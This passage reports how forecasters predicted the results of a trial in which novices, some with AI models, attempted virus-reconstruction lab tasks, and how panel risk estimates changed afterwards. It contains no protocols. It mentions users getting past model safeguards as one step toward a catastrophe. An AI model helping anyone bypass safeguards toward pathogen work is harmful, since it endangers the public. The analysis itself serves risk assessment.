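The later panel made the opposite mistake, overestimating capability. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. The panel's median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. The actual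 figures were 6.6% (about five people) and 5.2% (about four).

The trial had too few successes to rule out a small benefit from AI, but a 27% success rate would have meant about 21 people succeeding. Superforecasters came closest, forecasting 16% for the AI group, and virologists were furthest off at 40%. So within a single field, forecasters expected slower AI progress on a written test than occurred, and overestimated how much AI would help beginners with hands-on work. A single correction for "AI capability" would have improved one forecast and worsened the other.

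Learning the trial's results changed the panel's estimates of risk only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Those who had predicted the trial best started with a somewhat lower median, 0.18%, but their estimates varied so widely that the difference is little evidence of who is right.

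The small change makes sense, because a capability is only one condition for a catastrophe. Someone also has to want to cause harm, get past the model's safeguards, obtain the materials and make a pathogen that spreads faster than health authorities can respond. In the earlier study, the experts' estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would also fall far short of the 2022 tournament's definition of a catastrophe, which required more than 800 million deaths.
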